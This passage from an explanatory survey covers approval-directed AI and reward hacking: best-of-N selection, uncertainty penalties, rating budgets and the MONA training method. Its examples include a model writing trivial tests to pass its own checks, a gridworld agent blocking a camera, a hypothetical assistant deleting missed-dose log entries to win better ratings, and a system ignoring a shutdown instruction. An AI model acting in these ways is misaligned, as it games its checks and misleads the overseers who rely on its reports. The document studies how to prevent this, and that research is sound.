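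With a budget of 8,192 samples, the test saved between 21 and 32 per cent of them and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. It helped more on the problems where extra sampling lowered accuracy. With one predictor, accuracy on these problems fell from 19.0 per cent at 32 samples to 5.7 per cent at 8,192. The test raised accuracy at 8,192 to 11.6 per cent, recovering less than half of the loss.

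There is no predefined correct answer for how to act on a skipped dose, and some acceptable actions are better than others. Yano and colleagues leave such open-ended tasks to future work, but the competition they describe could also arise in these tasks if a predictor's scores vary more for bad actions than for good ones.

### Choosing with a score and training on it

The highest-approval rule uses only the order of the scores. If the four scores for the skipped dose were 0.504, 0.503, 0.502 and 0.501 instead of 0.82, 0.55, 0.31 and 0.04, the assistant would still remind the man. This is why a perfectly accurate predictor is always optimal for best-of-N, as Razin and colleagues prove. Reinforcement learning also needs gaps between the scores.

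Those nearly equal scores would hardly train a policy, because reinforcement learning makes an action more likely to the extent that its score exceeds the others'. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time that is inversely proportional to the cube root of the scores' variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the bound tenfold.

They also tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion weights, using a high-quality reward model in place of human raters. To make a second reward model that was perfectly accurate but poor for training, they shrank the gaps between the first one's scores without changing their order. Training on this second model improved the language model much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, which correctly ordered only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the language model's answers.

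Accuracy still matters in longer training. After enough training on an inaccurate predictor, true quality levels off earlier and can start to fall.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

If the winner's score is most likely to be wrong when the action is unfamiliar, a system can mark down unfamiliar actions. It then takes the candidate with the highest value of

f(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u is an estimate of the predictor's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the generator does produce the pharmacist call, which scores 0.93, and that u is 0.25 for the call and 0.05 for the more familiar reminder. With λ at 1, the call falls to 0.68 and the reminder to 0.77, so the assistant reminds the man. With λ at 0.5, the call wins by 0.805 to 0.795. The penalty protects against overrated actions, but it can also rule out good ones that few raters have seen.

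*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) estimates u without an ensemble. It trains a small second network to reproduce the predictor's internal representation of ordinary answers from the generator. This network's error is larger on answers unlike those it was trained on, so the error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Once the network is trained, each candidate requires two extra network computations, which can run in parallel and together take about as much computation as the original scoring.

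They tested the penalty on questions with known answers, with up to 512 candidates per question. They trained the second network only on school mathematics. Each entry below gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Questions | Predictor alone | Predictor with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
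| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning problems | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from a large N. In one case, the answer the predictor scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. But on the two harder sets of questions, the system did best when it ignored the predictor's score and chose the most familiar-looking answer. The score was making the choice worse, and only a λ large enough to make the score negligible can fix that.

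Other methods penalise distance from the generator's usual behaviour. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* describes two versions of one such method, regularised best-of-N. According to Yu and colleagues, one of them is impractical even for moderate N, because its computation grows with N². They also consider the more cautious rule by Huang and colleagues too conservative, because it seldom beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

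### Choosing at random among the best

Another way to rely less on the top score is to choose at random from the highest-scoring fraction of the candidates, such as the top tenth. Jessica Taylor called a system of this kind a quantilizer in 2016, and Gao and colleagues cite her work among the proposals for reducing overoptimisation. If the fraction is q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the generator.

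With q at one tenth, the system chooses the exploit that makes up one candidate in 1,000 at most 1 per cent of the time, no matter how many samples it draws. Ordinary best-of-N with 1,000 samples chooses it 63 per cent of the time. However, quantilizing loses some quality when the predictor is good. In the Gaussian case, a random choice from the top tenth has an average true quality of 1.24, compared with 2.29 for the best of 1,000.

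A small N limits the risk in a similar way, because best-of-N makes no action more than N times as likely. Taking the best of 10 therefore has the same tenfold limit as choosing at random from the top tenth, but its average true quality is only 1.09. A quantilizer does better within the same limit by drawing many more samples, such as 100, and picking one of the top 10 at random.

The limit is useful only if the generator is already fairly safe. If 4 out of 100 samples propose hiding the pill, and the predictor wrongly scores that action near the top, the assistant could still hide it 40 per cent of the time. These figures follow from the rule's definition and the Gaussian assumptions, so they do not measure how well the rule works with a real predictor.

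### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N makes higher-scoring candidates more likely without always taking the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the method. The system draws N candidates and chooses candidate i with a probability proportional to

exp(λ f(s, aᵢ))

In this formula, λ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. When λ is 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The table shows the formula applied to the skipped dose.

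| Candidate action | Score | Chance with λ = 5 | Chance with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind him | 0.82 | 73.7% | 93.1% |
| Phone his daughter | 0.55 | 19.1% | 6.3% |
| Do nothing | 0.31 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Hide the pill in his food | 0.04 | 1.5% | 0.04% |

The method needs no extra network or scoring. But it can still choose a bad action, even one that the predictor correctly scores near zero. A designer could first remove every candidate below a minimum score.

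In the robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues, soft selection among 75 candidates did somewhat better than always taking the top one. When the scorer's simulated arm responded too weakly, soft selection raised safe completions from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent and reduced attempts that broke a safety rule from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. When the arm responded too strongly, safe completions rose from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent and rule-breaking attempts fell from 9.5 to 7.2 per cent. With blurred object positions, safe completions rose by only about one percentage point. The researchers tried four settings, and each of these results used a different one that was the best or nearly the best for that case. No single setting was best in every case.

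Developers could choose N or λ in advance with HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues that looks for the value at which true quality peaks. It needs a set of answers with both predicted and true scores. For an approval predictor, people would have to rate a sample of actions much more carefully than usual to provide the true scores.

### Asking a person

A system can also hand a decision to a person when its scores don't clearly favor one action, for example when the top two are closer than some threshold. If the predictor learned from comparisons, developers can set the threshold as a probability. A gap of 0.4 means that about 60 per cent of raters are predicted to prefer the top action, since σ(0.4) is about 0.60.

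Uncertainty is a better reason to interrupt someone than a small gap between scores, especially when one of the candidates could do serious harm. A small gap alone is not a good reason, because two actions may score almost the same when either would do, as with two wordings of a reminder. With a margin of u on each side, the pharmacist call ranges from 0.68 to 1.18 and the reminder from 0.77 to 0.87. The ranges overlap, so the assistant would ask a carer which to do. Unlike a penalty, asking does not automatically favour the familiar action, and the carer's answer gives developers a new rating where it would most improve the predictor.

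Referring decisions to a person takes up their time and delays the action. An assistant that makes 200 decisions a day and refers 5 per cent of them sends the person ten questions a day. It needs a safe default in case nobody answers, and for some decisions waiting is harmful. Asking is impossible when actions follow each other within a fraction of a second, as in Mountain Car.

A rule of this kind also fails when the predictor is confidently wrong. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that discards every movement the scorer predicts to be unsafe and takes no action if none remain. With blurred positions, the robot still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75. The scorer had rated all of these movements safe, so no filter that relied on its predictions could have caught them. A system that asks for help only when its scores look doubtful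 would not have asked about them either.

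## How many ratings the method needs

As ratings accumulate, each one improves the system's choices by less. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues worked out how quickly these gains shrink by proving a limit on how much selection can gain from a given number of comparisons. They then checked whether trained predictors follow the same curve.

### A limit on the gain from selection

In their model, the true quality of every possible action is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each action suits a given situation with probability p. Raters compare M pairs of actions, which developers pick in advance without knowing which actions are good. The system can use the answers in any way, as long as its KL divergence from the generator averages no more than K nats. Its gain Δ is the average true quality of the actions it takes, minus μ. Under these assumptions,

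Δ ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where "min" picks the smaller of the two quantities and the logarithm is natural. Either the strength of selection or the amount of data sets the limit, and the proof handles each separately.

Suppose the system knows the quality of every action. Without selection, quality follows a bell curve. Raising its average by x standard deviations takes a divergence of at least x²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

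The limit from data applies no matter how strongly the system selects. M comparisons involve at most 2M different actions. In this model, the comparisons provide no information about any other action, so taking an unrated action gains nothing on average. Any gain must come from rated actions that suit the situation, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. The best of k draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 log k) above the mean. Replacing k with 1 + 2pM gives the second limit, where the 1 accounts for the option of taking an unrated action.

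For example, if p is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.26σ. A million comparisons, a hundred times as many, raise that limit by 37 per cent to 4.45σ.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that the limit is nearly the best possible. Developers could have raters compare every pair among about √(2M) actions, or 141 actions for 10,000 comparisons. When K and the number of suitable rated actions are large, selecting from the resulting ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit, even if the raters make random mistakes.

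They advise letting K grow only as fast as log M. If K grows more slowly, the system misses some of the possible gain. If it grows faster, the ratings cannot support the extra selection, and the system risks exploiting the predictor's errors. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1 when N is large, so the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. In the example, the two limits meet at about 545 candidates for 10,000 comparisons and about 54,000 for a million.

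The theorem does not directly limit a real predictor, because the theorem's model leaves out most of what a neural network does. A network that has learned that people disapprove of hiding a pill in food will also predict lower approval for hiding it in a drink. In the model, the qualities of different actions are independent, so a rating of one action gives no information about a similar one. The model represents generalisation only through p, the chance that a rated action is relevant again.

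### Testing the limit on trained predictors

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. The model labelled pairs of answers to questions that users had asked chatbots. The researchers trained predictors with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each predictor then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The researchers recorded each predictor's average gain at the number of answers that gave the highest true quality. Developers who can't measure true quality would have to guess that number, and would do somewhat worse.

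The best gain closely followed the curve a + b√(log M). With noise-free labels, this curve accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation between predictors of the same size, while a curve based on M itself accounted for only 57 per cent for the smallest predictor. For that predictor, log M fitted about as well as √(log M) (99.0 per cent against 99.2), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger predictors, √(log M) fitted better than log M with noise-free labels, by more than chance would explain.

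| Comparisons M | log M | √(log M) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.40 | 2.53 |
| 6,000 | 8.70 | 2.95 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 3.32 |
| 300,000 | 12.61 | 3.55 |

Over the whole range, 500 times more comparisons raise √(log M) by about 40 per cent. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add only 22 per cent. Even if plain log M is the right curve, the first 500-fold increase only doubles it. (The measured gain need not rise by exactly these percentages, because the fitted curve has a free starting level, a.)

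The true scores did not follow a bell curve exactly, so the pattern seems to hold even when scores depart somewhat from the theory's assumptions. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human raters.

### Why 900 judgements could teach a backflip

Some early systems learned from very few ratings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 human judgements. For each judgement, a person watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. In their experiments with contractors, a judgement took three to five seconds on average.

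The backflip shows how few judgements a predictor can need. Teaching it took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours. However, the method was reinforcement learning from human feedback rather than the highest-approval rule, and the raters judged short stretches of movement instead of proposed actions.

The task was very narrow, though. One robot had to learn one movement, and a short formula can describe that movement well enough to teach it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives one that multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on height and two other measurements. The formula took two hours to write and produced a less elegant backflip than human feedback did.

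The other robot tasks, eight standard ones, were similarly simple. Their true scores were also simple formulas, and the raters' instructions were similarly short, such as preferring the robot that moved right fastest. With about 700 judgements per task, the predictors trained robots nearly as well as the true scores did. Atari games took 5,500 judgements, with mixed results. In Qbert, the program trained on people's judgements never learned to pass the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

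The theoretical limit takes this difference between narrow and broad tasks into account. In a narrow task, almost every judgement bears on almost every decision, so p is close to 1, and 900 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.87σ. If p were 0.001, the same 900 comparisons would allow only 1.43σ, and reaching 3.87σ would take 900,000. A home-care assistant deals with medicines, falls, visitors and money, so a judgement about a skipped dose bears on only a small part of its work. The results from Deep TAMER's 15 minutes of feedback and from the 20 people who rated 50 actions also come from narrow tasks.

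### Which actions to send to raters

Developers can choose pairs of actions for rating at random, which takes no extra work but wastes ratings on pairs that the predictor already orders correctly. They can instead choose pairs on which an ensemble of predictors disagrees. Suppose three predictors estimate the probability that raters would prefer the reminder over the pharmacist call, and give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A rater's answer would show which predictor is closest. If all three gave 0.5, one more answer would add little information, because the predictors would already agree that raters are split.

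Christiano and colleagues drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent raters the pairs on which three predictors disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

In the largest recent success, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a language model with nine billion weights while collecting comparisons between its answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and 100 small scoring heads estimated which answer in each pair a rater would prefer. The researchers then sent the pair on which the heads disagreed most for rating. When one question asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the heads disagreed most on "positive" and "Neutral", and least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

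With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000 collected in advance. A reward model trained on human feedback stood in for the raters. Asghari and colleagues project that a million comparisons would match a billion collected in advance, but that figure extends a fitted curve far beyond their data. Because the curve rises slowly, a small improvement in performance can also look like a huge reduction in the number of comparisons needed. Going from a million comparisons to a billion raises √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, by only 22 per cent, so a method that did 22 per cent better on that scale could appear to need a thousandth as many.

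Other studies found little or no benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested choosing questions on which a language model was uncertain, and then pairs of answers with a large gap in predicted quality. Across several models with up to seven billion weights, this did not consistently improve on random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help one small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

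The results depend partly on how well a method estimates uncertainty. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing pairs at random when the estimates came from an ensemble, but not when they came from randomly switching off parts of one network. The paper's own method of estimating uncertainty did no better with uncertain pairs than with random ones.

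Some rules also pick pairs of answers that are too similar in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested rules designed to find the best answers quickly. These rules found good answers, but the two in each pair were so close in quality that a predictor learned less from them than from random pairs. Rules that picked pairs with a clear difference in quality worked better.

For the highest-approval rule, the most useful actions to rate may be those the system is about to take. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a fault, as in the earlier example, three randomly chosen candidates will include an exploit about 0.3 per cent of the time. But a system that picks the best of 1,000 candidates will choose an exploit in 63 per cent of its decisions, so three of its choices will include one about 95 per cent of the time. A rater who sees those choices will probably discover the fault at once.

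*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) develops a related idea mathematically, choosing comparisons that target uncertainty that could change which actions the system favours. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested its own rule for choosing comparisons by having the resulting predictors pick the best of eight answers. Their picks scored higher on two reward models than those of predictors trained with rival rules.

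Raters should also see answers below the top choices, however, because mediocre answers help a predictor learn the limits of acceptable behaviour. When Pukdee and colleagues trained predictors on safety data, adding low-scoring answers to the candidates improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it.

They also found that 2,048 labels identifying the best of 16 answers were as useful as 8,192 labels identifying the better of two. But a rater who finds the best of 16 by comparing pairs has to make 15 comparisons per label, or 30,720 in all. Labeling sets of 16 therefore saves work only if the rater can spot the best answer quickly.

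### Why ratings go out of date

Ratings collected before training cover the behaviour of an untrained system. Christiano and colleagues compared collecting all the ratings at the start with collecting them throughout training, using ratings simulated from the tasks' true scores. Predictors trained on the early ratings alone captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely.

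*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that as the program explores, it reaches situations no rater has judged. The predictor overrates some of them, and the program learns to seek those out.

The solution was to keep collecting comparisons during training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons covered the untrained robot's behaviour, and the rest were collected throughout training at a gradually falling rate. For Atari, the predictor trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that older labels would not outweigh newer ones. People still had to review only about 0.1 per cent of the program's behaviour.

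Asghari and colleagues found the same advantage with language models. Their systems did much better when the researchers collected comparisons of the current model's answers, either in blocks of 25,600 or continuously, than when they collected only comparisons of the original model's answers.

Under the highest-approval rule, the system's choices change even though the generator stays fixed. Once raters have marked down one overrated action and developers have retrained the predictor, a different action ranks first, and it may be overrated too. Developers therefore need new ratings each time they retrain the predictor, increase N or use the system in new kinds of situation. Aouad and colleagues proved their limit for pairs that developers fix in advance, and they leave open how it changes when developers choose later pairs based on earlier answers.

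### Ratings from AI models

AI models can supply far more ratings than people can, at much lower cost. How well they agree with people depends on the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge decided whether chatbot answers broke a stated rule. The AI agreed with individual people 86.7 per cent of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (88.9 per cent). In *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), two people and an AI judge scored how fully answers respected one person's preferences. The two people gave the same score 80 per cent of the time, but the AI matched one of them only 60 per cent of the time and the other 64 per cent. Both studies were small, with 90 items in the first and about 45 in the second.

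Researchers often compare an AI's answers with the majority verdict of several people. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), for instance, reports that GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3 per cent of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that when raters disagree, pooling their answers can make an AI judge seem to match or beat people. This is partly because a majority can be right more often than any one person. Suppose people and the AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Two people then agree 68 per cent of the time, but the AI agrees with the majority of three people 74 per cent of the time.

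For the same reason, a predictor can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. In the example above, a perfect predictor would agree with any one person 80 per cent of the time, although two people agree only 68 per cent of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports and agreed with each other 71.4 per cent of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical upper bound on a predictor's accuracy, though it is not a strict one. The experts agreed less on arts and daily life than on law and science, which suggests that a home-care assistant would need more ratings per decision than a legal one.

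As with human raters, collecting more ratings from an AI does not correct its biases, so people still have to check some of the ratings. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested a way to choose which ones. They had GPT-4o label the better answer in every pair in a dataset, trained a predictor on those labels, and then looked for labels that the predictor rated as unlikely. They automatically reversed the least likely labels and replaced the next least likely with human labels. Then they retrained the predictor, giving the human labels extra weight and leaving out doubtful AI labels, and repeated the process.

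On a dataset of chatbot conversations, this raised accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent with human labels for only 6 per cent of the pairs. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped only slightly. In a separate test without human labels, five rounds of retraining raised accuracy only from 75.0 to 75.7 per cent.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, using a collection of 40 million comparisons. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data did not improve the predictor. In a smaller test, its average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when AI models filtered the extra pairs and by 2.3 points when people did.

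Human checking raised the score by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each case, a search engine and AI assistants.

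## Why rate actions instead of outcomes

Judging actions takes a lot of people's time. Outcome-based training, in which developers reward a system for what happens after it acts, often takes less. For example, a sensor in the pillbox could record whether the man's pill was gone, and nobody would have to judge whether the assistant had behaved well. The main reason to rate actions anyway is safety. Training on the sensor's record favours anything that improves the record, including hiding pills in food and emptying the pillbox into the bin.

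### What mistakes in the ratings do

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano gave the example of a bad rater who has become apathetic and looks at proposed actions only superficially. He argued that a system that predicted this person's approval would behave listlessly, and people would soon notice. It would not aggressively pursue a distorted version of the person's values. A system with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous, because hiding the mistake helps it reach the goal.

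Suppose careless raters rate all four actions for the skipped dose at about 0.5. The assistant then reminds the man on some evenings and does nothing on others, and his daughter complains. If developers had instead given it the goal of getting the man to swallow as many pills as possible, it would do best to hide the pill in his food and keep his daughter from finding out.

Christiano allowed one exception, a rater who deliberately approves of actions that conceal the problem. Strong selection creates another. A system that searches thousands of candidate actions may choose a rare one that the predictor badly overrates, and that action need not be listless. Even then, the system gains nothing by defending the mistake. It stops choosing the action once raters have marked it down and developers have retrained the predictor.

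### No final goal to lock in

A system that pursues a fixed goal may never correct an error in it, because changing the goal would make the current one harder to achieve. Christiano thought designers could also lock in subtler mistakes, such as a bad theory of rational choice or a bad way of handling infinite quantities. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he argued that an approval-directed system commits its designers to very few such theories or methods. If a theory recommended a recognisably repugnant action, people would not approve of it, so the action's predicted rating would be low.

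The same argument applies to shutting down. Suppose a user has firmly told a system to turn itself off, but the system calculates that it could serve the user better by staying on. A system whose goal is to serve the user then has a reason to ignore the instruction. An approval-directed system turns off if the user would approve of that. It makes exceptions only where the user would make them, given what the system knows.

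Whether the system stays approval-directed also depends on the raters' judgement. Christiano saw it as an advantage that such a system could redesign itself, or even replace its rater, if the current rater approved. But if raters would approve of handing their job to someone unsuitable, the system will help them do it.

### Why manipulating the rater does not pay

A system that learns from people's ratings might try to influence those people. Demski (2018) explains in *Stable Pointers to Value II* why approval-directed systems have less reason to do this, comparing them with an earlier solution to a simpler problem. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, sets out the comparison in four steps.

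1. A system acts to maximise the output of a scoring program. It can get the highest output by editing the program. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, which means getting reward by tampering with its source.
2. Designers solve this by having the system score every plan with the program as it is now. The plan to edit the program then scores badly, because it achieves nothing that the unedited program counts as good.
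3. Now suppose the score comes from a person. A system that maximises the person's later evaluations can raise them by deceiving or manipulating the person, which Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading.
4. An approval-directed system uses the judgement of the person as they are now. The plan to manipulate them gets a low rating, because they don't want to be manipulated.

In an invented example, a daughter rates an AI assistant's actions and reads its log of her father's missed doses. The assistant could delete the missed doses from the log. If asked now, she would rate that action 0.04. But if the assistant did it, she would think her father was doing well and rate the assistant's next ten actions 0.9 each instead of 0.6.

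| Candidate action | Rating now | Next ten ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind him and keep the log accurate | 0.82 | 6.0 | 6.82 |
| Delete the missed doses | 0.04 | 9.0 | 9.04 |

A system that maximised the total would delete the entries. The highest-approval rule compares only 0.82 with 0.04, so the assistant gives the reminder.

This works only if the action has not yet influenced the person rating it. In Christiano's version of Arthur that learns from examples, Arthur predicts the rating Hugh will enter later, which Christiano noted depends on what Arthur does now. Arthur could therefore predict a high rating for an action because taking it would change Hugh's mind about it. Raters can avoid this by judging proposals before the system carries them out, but reading a proposal can also influence the rater. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that a system might select actions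 whose description alone distorts the viewer's judgement, and that some researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

Demski thought the approach left two problems open. Designers need a reason to trust the learned model of the rater, and a system that judges one action at a time has to compete with systems that plan ahead.

### MONA and its objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into a training method, MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. For example, a system might delete log entries to get better ratings the following week.

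Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise Q(s, a), the sum of the present reward and the discounted later ones. MONA keeps the present reward and replaces the rest with a judgement:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the rater's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The highest-approval rule maximises rᴬ alone. But MONA uses rᴬ to train a policy, so the experiments test myopic approval and not selecting candidate actions by predicted score.

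Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which variables a system has an incentive to control. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A system has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward that counts towards the action's score. Under ordinary training, all later rewards count, and a path leads to each of them:

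action → immediate state → next state → … → later reward

The system therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the present approval count. The action affects both only through the immediate state, so the system has no incentive to control anything later.

The proof is short because the diagram already assumes that approval does not depend on later states. The theorem still leaves an incentive to control the present approval, so myopia does not prevent, for example, flattery within a single answer. The lack of an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour, because a myopic system can still carry out a multi-step hack by accident if each step happens to look good at the time.

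### Tests that are too easy

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on programming problems. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer because it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to show any improvement.

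Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's score also affected how the model learned to write tests. Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial set are both correct, and the program passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The score for the tests has a weight of 0.1. Ignoring the length penalty, the rewards for the choice of tests are as follows.

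| Tests | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. The myopically trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher measured rewards but worse results on good tests the model had not seen. In the myopic runs, the model also tried the hacking strategy, but training did not reinforce it.

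As the table shows, myopic training gave no reward for thorough tests either. The model's varied tests probably came from what it had learned before the experiment. If its habits had been worse, this approval signal would not have corrected them.

### Blocking the camera

In another experiment, a program moves around a simple simulated four-by-four grid and can push two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in only one box, so the game ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. But the program can block the camera with one box and then score with both.

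Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval signal from how good each move was for a program that did the job as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from their published data.

| Training | Pushed in one box, as intended | Blocked the camera and hacked the reward | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

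MONA also trained a program to stop blocking the camera when it had done so every time at the start of training. The method can therefore remove this behavior as well as keep a program from learning it.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate versions, in which training took some future steps into account. The program blocked the camera more often as this horizon grew longer. When they added random errors to the approval signal, the program needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. But even with large errors, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

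The 99.9 per cent figure depends on an approval signal calculated from the correct behaviour, which no rater or predictor could match in a realistic task. Heath therefore replaced that signal with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking, and approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the program never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time and mostly failed.

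That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath also points out that a program that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval still protects against hacking once a program is competent.

A third experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a language model reviewed loan applications, had a similar result to the first two. None of the three experiments used human raters.

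### When approval depends on what happened

The protection fails if the rater scores an action by its observed outcome. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan experiment, where the model summarises an application and then decides on it from the summary alone, without being allowed to use the applicant's nationality. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision, and used the score for that decision as the approval instead of a judgement of the summary. The model being trained learned to write more positive or more negative summaries depending on nationality, and the fixed copy based its decisions on their tone.

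Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In one of the safest, the rater asks whether the action would help if the rater had to finish the task personally. In a less restrictive one, the rater predicts how useful the action will be if the system continues, without watching what it does. Raters could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on the result. But traders might foresee that a hack will earn a high score and bet on it, and the rater would then reward the hack without understanding it. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the rater watches the whole task in the real world and scores each action by the final result, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

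This ranking conflicts with part of Christiano's original proposal, which allowed Hugh the benefit of hindsight. Hindsight helps a rater judge whether a plan worked, but it also leads the rater to give high ratings to plans that only appear to have worked. Some existing feedback has this fault. Deep TAMER's trainers, for instance, waited to see how many bowling pins fell before they pressed a key to give feedback.

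Raters can still see some results, however. In the discussion of *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post on the same work, one reply recommends showing the supervisor of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. According to the reply, this seems safe and should help avoid many simple errors.

### Whether the predictor could learn a goal

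The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system choosing actions by predicted approval could still pursue a goal if its predictor learned one. Suppose raters approve of reminding a man about his pills, booking his check-ups and replacing the battery in his smoke alarm. A network trained on these ratings might learn the many considerations behind them, or it might learn that people approve of whatever maximises one quantity, such as the man's life expectancy. The two predictors would agree on almost every ordinary action but disagree about extreme ones, such as locking him in so that he can't fall in the street. In Yudkowsky's worst case, the learned quantity differs so much from what people care about that the system kills its users.

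Christiano replied that this would be an obviously bad prediction, since it takes very little knowledge of people to see that they do not approve of actions that kill them. He considered it an open question how hard it is for a machine to notice that such a prediction is wrong, or at least uncertain, and how far the mistake seems obvious to us only because we are human. Language models have since learned a great deal about people from text. In the test by Wynn and colleagues, most of the chatbots rarely chose immoral actions, but the test covered everyday actions, and Yudkowsky's objection is about extreme ones.

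In the same discussion, Ryan Carey pointed out that Christiano's reply is more convincing for the kinds of actions people normally take. A system that searches widely for the highest score may find actions far outside that range, where the predictor generalises least reliably. Yudkowsky's case is therefore less likely when the generator proposes only a few candidates, most of them ordinary actions.

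Christiano also expected the predictor to infer goals, which narrows the disagreement. In *Learn policies or goals?*, he considered the objection that ratings of individual decisions are hard to obtain, while evidence about what people want is plentiful. He answered that a predictor would need only enough ratings to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that people approve of actions that lead to outcomes they want. It could then infer those outcomes from people's behavior.

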